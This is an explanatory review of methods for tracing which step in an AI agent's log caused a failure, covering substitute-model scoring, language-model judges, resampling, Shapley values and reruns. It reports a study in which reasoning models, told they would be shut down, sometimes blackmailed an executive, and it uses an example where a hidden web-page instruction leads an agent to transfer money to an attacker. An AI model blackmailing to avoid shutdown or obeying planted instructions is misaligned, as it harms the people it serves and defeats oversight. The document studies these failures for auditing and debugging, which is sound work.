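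Other results support the same conclusion. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the labelled source for 60.4 per cent of the questions from the log alone, without using GPT-4.1's weights or probabilities. A system that combined three substitute models with a fourth to settle disagreements reached 64.5 per cent. Weighting tokens by their similarity to the question improved the ranking of the source on all three small models, although similarity between words is not evidence of what a model used. Two reviewers who checked the labels flagged 17.6 per cent of them, always because another source was also plausible.

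Liu and colleagues say that their traces describe evidence in the visible log and are distinct from causal attribution inside the acting model. Such a trace may be all an auditor needs to check whether a ZIP code came from the customer's records or has no source in the log. It isn't enough for an engineer who wants to know which part of the log to change to make the agent act differently.

A better way to test a substitute model is to compare its scores with the acting model's own, as *AttriBoT* did for documents. A developer with access to the acting model could do this on a sample of logs before using a smaller model on the rest. An outside auditor usually can't, and should state that the scores come from the substitute.

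### Language models as judges

A language model can also act as a judge, reading the log and naming the step that went wrong without computing scores. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) tested this on Who&When, a collection of 184 failures by teams of agents. Three experts read the logs and identified the earliest step whose correction would have turned each failure into a success. Random guessing finds this step 19.1 per cent of the time in short logs from automatically designed teams and 4.2 per cent of the time in longer logs from a hand-built system. Without the solution to the task, GPT-4o found it in 13.5 to 16.6 per cent of the short logs, depending on the prompt, which is worse than guessing, and in 3.5 to 8.8 per cent of the long ones. The gradient method of Liu and colleagues reached 23.8 per cent on the short logs and 15.5 per cent on the long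 ones. Judges have since improved. *AgenTracer* (Zhang et al., 2026) reports that a judge with 8 billion parameters, trained for this task, beat much larger general models by up to 18.18 per cent. In *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin et al., 2026), a language model traces how an error spreads through the log and assesses possible repairs without running the agent. With five recent models, this method found the exact step in 40 to 52 per cent of the short logs and 22 to 31 per cent of the long ones, and more capable models weren't clearly better. Because these judges are still wrong so often, their answers are best treated as suggestions for which step to test first.

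## Checking a log attribution by running the agent again

Testing a suspected step means returning the agent to that point, changing something and letting it continue. The result can differ from that of deleting text from a finished log. In the bank example, deleting the web page changed little because the agent's note stayed in the log, but an agent that had never read the page would have had no reason to write the note. Deletion can also exaggerate a step's influence. Deleting the note makes the recorded transfer much less likely, but a live agent could write the note again or copy the account number straight from the page.

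Leave-one-out also scores one exact text, while a rerun can count every outcome that sends money to the attacker.

The point where the rerun starts determines which effect it measures. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, point out that an error may already have changed the world, for example by emptying an account. Editing the agent's history after that change measures only the effect of what the agent sees. To measure the error's whole effect, the rerun has to start before the error happened.

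### Redrawing one step

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes a procedure for finding the step that caused a failure:

1. Restore what the agent had in front of it before step k: the system prompt, the tool descriptions and all earlier messages.
2. Draw step k again from the same model, changing nothing else.
3. Let the agent continue to the end and record whether the outcome is bad.
4. Repeat this many times, and compute the difference from the recorded run with a confidence interval.

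This is resampling. The software can also force a particular action, replace a tool result, edit the history or switch to another model.

The repetitions are necessary because the agent's choices are partly random. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) describes a coding agent that read a test file and fixed a bug. A second run from the same point opened the documentation instead and failed. According to the paper, one such pair doesn't establish what the choice contributed to the outcome. If 3 of 10 continuations fail, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the failure rate runs from 11 to 60 per cent. If 30 of 100 fail, it narrows to 22 to 40 per cent.

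Redrawing a step has a less obvious problem. Suppose a run has three steps and only step 2 affects the outcome. Step 2 went wrong in the recorded run, and it goes wrong with probability 0.3 each time the agent redraws it.

| Step redrawn | Failure rate | Fall from the recorded run |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Step 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Step 3 | 1 | 0 |

Step 1 has no influence, but it gets the same score as step 2 because a run that restarts at step 1 also resamples step 2. Shah therefore picks the latest step whose confidence interval excludes zero, which here is step 2. Restarting the run after step 2 no longer rescues it.

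The rule depends on the number of continuations. If redrawing step 3 rescued 5 per cent of runs, 20 continuations would probably miss the effect, but 1,000 would detect it and the rule would switch to step 3. It is safer to look at how much the chance of success falls at each step. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, define the fall at step t as

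Δₜ = V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ)

where V(hₜ) is the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from the history after step t. In the example, V is 0.7 before and after step 1 and 0 after step 2, so the whole fall of 0.7 belongs to step 2.

Resampling measures the effect of the agent's own choices, so it can miss a cause outside them. If an agent always obeys an instruction hidden in a web page, every continuation fails and resampling doesn't attribute the failure to any step. To detect this cause, the tester has to replace the page with a harmless version and run the agent from there.

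### When two steps cause a failure together

Suppose a run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and each step, when redrawn, goes wrong independently with probability 0.3. Redrawing one step and keeping the other as recorded lowers the failure rate from 1 to 0.3. Redrawing both lowers it to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so the two steps together account for 0.91 of the failure rate.

| Method | First step | Second step | Sum |
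|---|---|---|---|
| Redraw one step, keep the other | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.40 |
| Fall in the chance of success | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Shapley values | 0.455 | 0.455 | 0.91 |

The first method counts part of the effect twice. The second gets the total right but assigns more of it to the later step, much as incremental scoring depends on the order of a log. Shapley values average each step's contribution over both orders. Whichever step the tester redraws first accounts for 0.7 and the other for the remaining 0.21, so each step's share is 0.455.

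In a simulation with these probabilities, Shah's software estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for two steps and a value near 0 for an irrelevant third. Computing Shapley values takes many more runs and sometimes combines a redrawn early step with a recorded later one. This can create a history that the agent would never have produced, such as a refund for an order it hadn't looked up.

Shah's validation uses only synthetic cases like these two. They show that the calculations work when the answer is known, but they don't measure accuracy on real agents. The demonstrations also use mock tools.

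### Resampling written reasoning

The largest resampling experiments were run on models that write out their reasoning before answering. This reasoning is easier to rerun than an agent log because there are no tools or files to restore.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, studied 20 solutions by a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to ten difficult mathematics problems, one correct and one incorrect solution for each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences. At each sentence, the researchers generated 100 continuations with the sentence and 100 in which the model drew a new one. They kept only replacements with a clearly different meaning and compared the distributions of final answers:

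importance(Sᵢ) = D[p(answer | Sᵢ replaced) ‖ p(answer | Sᵢ kept)]

D is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so 0 means no effect.

Under resampling, sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work scored higher than those that carried out calculations. An older test, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces an immediate answer, scored calculations highest. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until it began converting the number to decimal in sentence 13, which led it to the correct answer, 19. Resampling showed that accuracy rose sharply at that sentence, but forced answers did not show the rise because the model had not yet done the calculation.

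Bogdan and colleagues also blocked the model's attention to one sentence at a time and measured the effect on each later sentence. This resembles deletion from a finished log, since the later text stays fixed. The correlation with the resampling results averaged only 0.20 across the solutions, and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. The correlation is low partly because of noise and partly because blocking attention captures only a sentence's direct effect, while resampling also includes the effect of everything the model goes on to write because of it.

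A model may also repeat an idea after someone removes the sentence that expressed it. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) attributes the small effect of altering single steps to this kind of redundancy. In *Thought Branches* (2025), Macar, Bogdan and colleagues resampled until the idea no longer appeared. They call the number of attempts the sentence's resilience, and they measured the sentence's importance only in continuations where nothing similar reappeared.

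They applied this to a scenario in which an AI assistant reads company emails and learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Four reasoning models sometimes responded with blackmail. The researchers took 20 such responses from each model and generated 100 continuations per sentence.

Statements in the reasoning that seem to reveal an obvious motive, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", had an importance of only about 0.001 to 0.003 and disappeared after about one to four attempts. Sentences that planned the blackmail mattered more. The statements about survival therefore had little effect on the decision, but the experiment doesn't rule out self-preservation as a motive, because the emails about the shutdown stayed in the prompt throughout and a model can act on a motive without writing it down.

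Macar and colleagues also inserted sentences meant to discourage blackmail, for example by expressing doubt. The sentences they wrote themselves had effects close to zero. Sentences with similar meanings that the model had generated at that point had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. Testing a step with text the agent would never have written can therefore make the step look unimportant.

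*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how little a step's wording reveals about its effect on the answer. In one solution to a geometry problem, the model twice checked for a mistake. The first check left the probability of its eventual answer unchanged. The second, which looked much the same, uncovered a sign error and raised that probability from about 52 to 94 per cent. Language models that read the solutions without special training were poor at picking out the steps that mattered.

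A step that scores 0 can still be necessary. Du and colleagues describe a model that evaluates a logical expression correctly every time. The model needs each intermediate calculation, but resampling one changes nothing because the model does the same calculation again.

### Corrected steps and labelled mistakes

Other researchers correct a step instead of redrawing it. To label training data for the AgenTracer judge, Zhang et al. gave a language model the failed log and the solution to the task. The model proposed a small correction for each step in turn, and the agents continued from the corrected step. The researchers labelled the earliest step whose correction led to success. They also damaged steps in successful runs and kept the cases that then failed. The two methods produced more than 2,000 labelled failures.

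The earliest successful correction can come well before the step that Shah's rule would select. For example, a good hint at step 2 may prevent a mistake that the agent made at step 9. The published procedure also runs each correction only once, so it can count a lucky recovery as a repair. If each run has a one-in-five chance of recovering regardless of the correction, the search has a 67 per cent chance of stopping within the first five steps.

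Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, control for luck with a placebo. They restore a simulated company's records to their state before the chosen step, insert a corrected action and let the agent continue five times. Then they do the same with the agent's original action and subtract that success rate from the first. They tested 62 failures that the agents repeated fairly reliably, but restarting at a random step with the original action still led to success 27.7 per cent of the time. Many of those restarts probably came before the mistake and gave the agent another chance to avoid it.

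Thirteen language models proposed corrections. Grok 4.7's corrections led to success 55.8 per cent of the time, 51.3 percentage points more than the placebo. GPT-6 Astra agreed most often with the other models about which step was decisive, but ranked eighth at repairing failures. The differences in repair were too small to rank the models reliably, so this only suggests that agreement and repair are separate skills.

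Shen and colleagues tested labels more directly on coding tasks. They restarted an agent from many points in 47 failed runs and measured its chance of success. Four language models had marked what they judged to be the first mistake in each run. At 64 of the 95 marked steps tested, the measured chance of success didn't fall. Many of these estimates used only 16 continuations on each side of the step, so some small falls may have gone undetected. Most labels also missed the largest falls. Only 7 of 162 labels matched the decisive step or the narrow range that contained it.

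In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success fell over several steps, so no single step accounted for the failure. In simulations based on the measured curves, even the full procedure identified the exact step with the largest fall only 28 per cent of the time. It was better at finding a point after which the agent had almost no chance of success, which it did in all 47 runs.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports a similar result for customer-service tasks. Only 66 of 596 failures contained an action that made the goal unreachable. In most of the others, the agent gave up while success was still possible.

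No published study appears to compare reruns with gradient or leave-one-out scores on the same agent logs. The closest result is in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026), which learned small internal edits that steer a model's reasoning. It scored the edits with integrated gradients, then switched them off one at a time and reran the later computation. The median rank correlation between the scores and the effects was 0.58 for one model and 0.68 for another. Half of the edits tested were those with the largest scores, which probably made the agreement look stronger than it would be for typical edits. A tool result in an agent log is also very different from an internal edit, so these figures don't justify replacing reruns with gradients.

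### Restoring the run

The reliability of a rerun depends on how accurately the original state is restored. Shen and colleagues reran the recorded commands and compared every result with the original. They could reconstruct 74 per cent of the runs. The other runs printed values that changed each time.

Restored copies of a saved state can also agree with one another yet behave differently from the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools fail at random, then ran a fixed program from each state with no language model involved. Five restored copies of each state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 states when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. The copies had left out the position of the random number generator, and saving it as well removed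 every difference.

All of these runs had the same final outcome, so the experiment doesn't show how often such errors would change an attribution. But it shows that comparing restored copies only with one another is not enough, and that at least one comparison has to be with the original run as it continues without interruption.

Models offered as online services can give different outputs for the same input even at temperature 0, where the most likely token is always favoured. Users can't remove this variation, because it arises from the provider processing requests in changing batches. An exact rerun may be impossible, but a tester can still compare many continuations of the edited log with many of the unedited log. Both sets should be newly generated, since the provider may have changed the model after the recorded run.

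Runs also diverge quickly. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) removed the option that a web agent had chosen at its first step. One step later, the original and altered runs made the same choice only 28 per cent of the time, and they were often on different pages. Comparing step 8 of one run with step 8 of the other would therefore mean little, but their final outcomes can still be compared.

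Tools with side effects need a substitute during reruns. Otherwise, investigating why an agent sent a payment could mean sending real money repeatedly. A test copy of the bank's system can return realistic results, but the findings apply to the real system only if the copy behaves like it.

The method for scoring outcomes must also be reliable. Suppose a language model judges them and misclassifies 10 per cent of the good outcomes and 10 per cent of the bad ones. A true difference of 0.7 between two failure rates would then be measured as 0.56. If the judge makes more mistakes on one group of runs than the other, the measured rates can differ even when the true rates are the same. A fixed rule, such as checking whether money reached the wrong account, is better whenever one is available.

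### When to run the agent again

Reruns take too much computation for routine monitoring. Shen and colleagues needed an average of 331 continuations per failed run, and sampling 100 continuations at every sentence of an average *Thought Anchors* solution requires more than 14,000. Methods that score a finished log need far fewer model runs.

Reruns are worth the money when someone will act on the answer, for example by rewriting a system prompt, withdrawing a tool or assigning blame for a serious loss. Resampling is most informative when the agent sometimes succeeds. In the coding study, the agent solved 77 of 150 tasks in all eight attempts and 28 in none. If the agent always fails, resampling its steps can't show which one matters, so the tester has to correct an action or change an input instead.

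To avoid testing every step, a tester can start by running a few continuations from widely spaced points, find the interval where the chance of success falls most, and add points there. Attribution scores can suggest further steps to test, but the search shouldn't depend on them. When Shen and colleagues simulated searches that began at the step marked by a language model, the first guess was right in only 40 of 940 attempts, and starting there saved very little work. Once the search reaches a single step, the tester can run the agent from that point with the step changed and, as a placebo, with the original step, then compare the two failure rates.

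If the tools can't run again but the model is still available, a tester can do a partial rerun. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) keeps the log fixed up to a decision, edits what the model sees and samples only the next action again, without carrying it out. In the bank example, the tester would replace the hidden instruction with harmless text and count how often the agent's next message still plans the transfer. This takes little compute and has no side effects, but it tests only one decision, and the agent might still have gone wrong later.

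An outside auditor may have only the log. The best option is then leave-one-out with a substitute model: remove the suspected source and every later repetition of it, and measure how the probability of the recorded action changes. A drop supports the claim that the text made the action more likely for the substitute model, but not that the original agent would have acted differently without it.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp would also accept a score that takes less compute if its users had validated it on representative runs where rerunning the agent had confirmed the cause. A developer could collect such runs from similar tasks in a test environment, then report how often the score identifies the confirmed cause.
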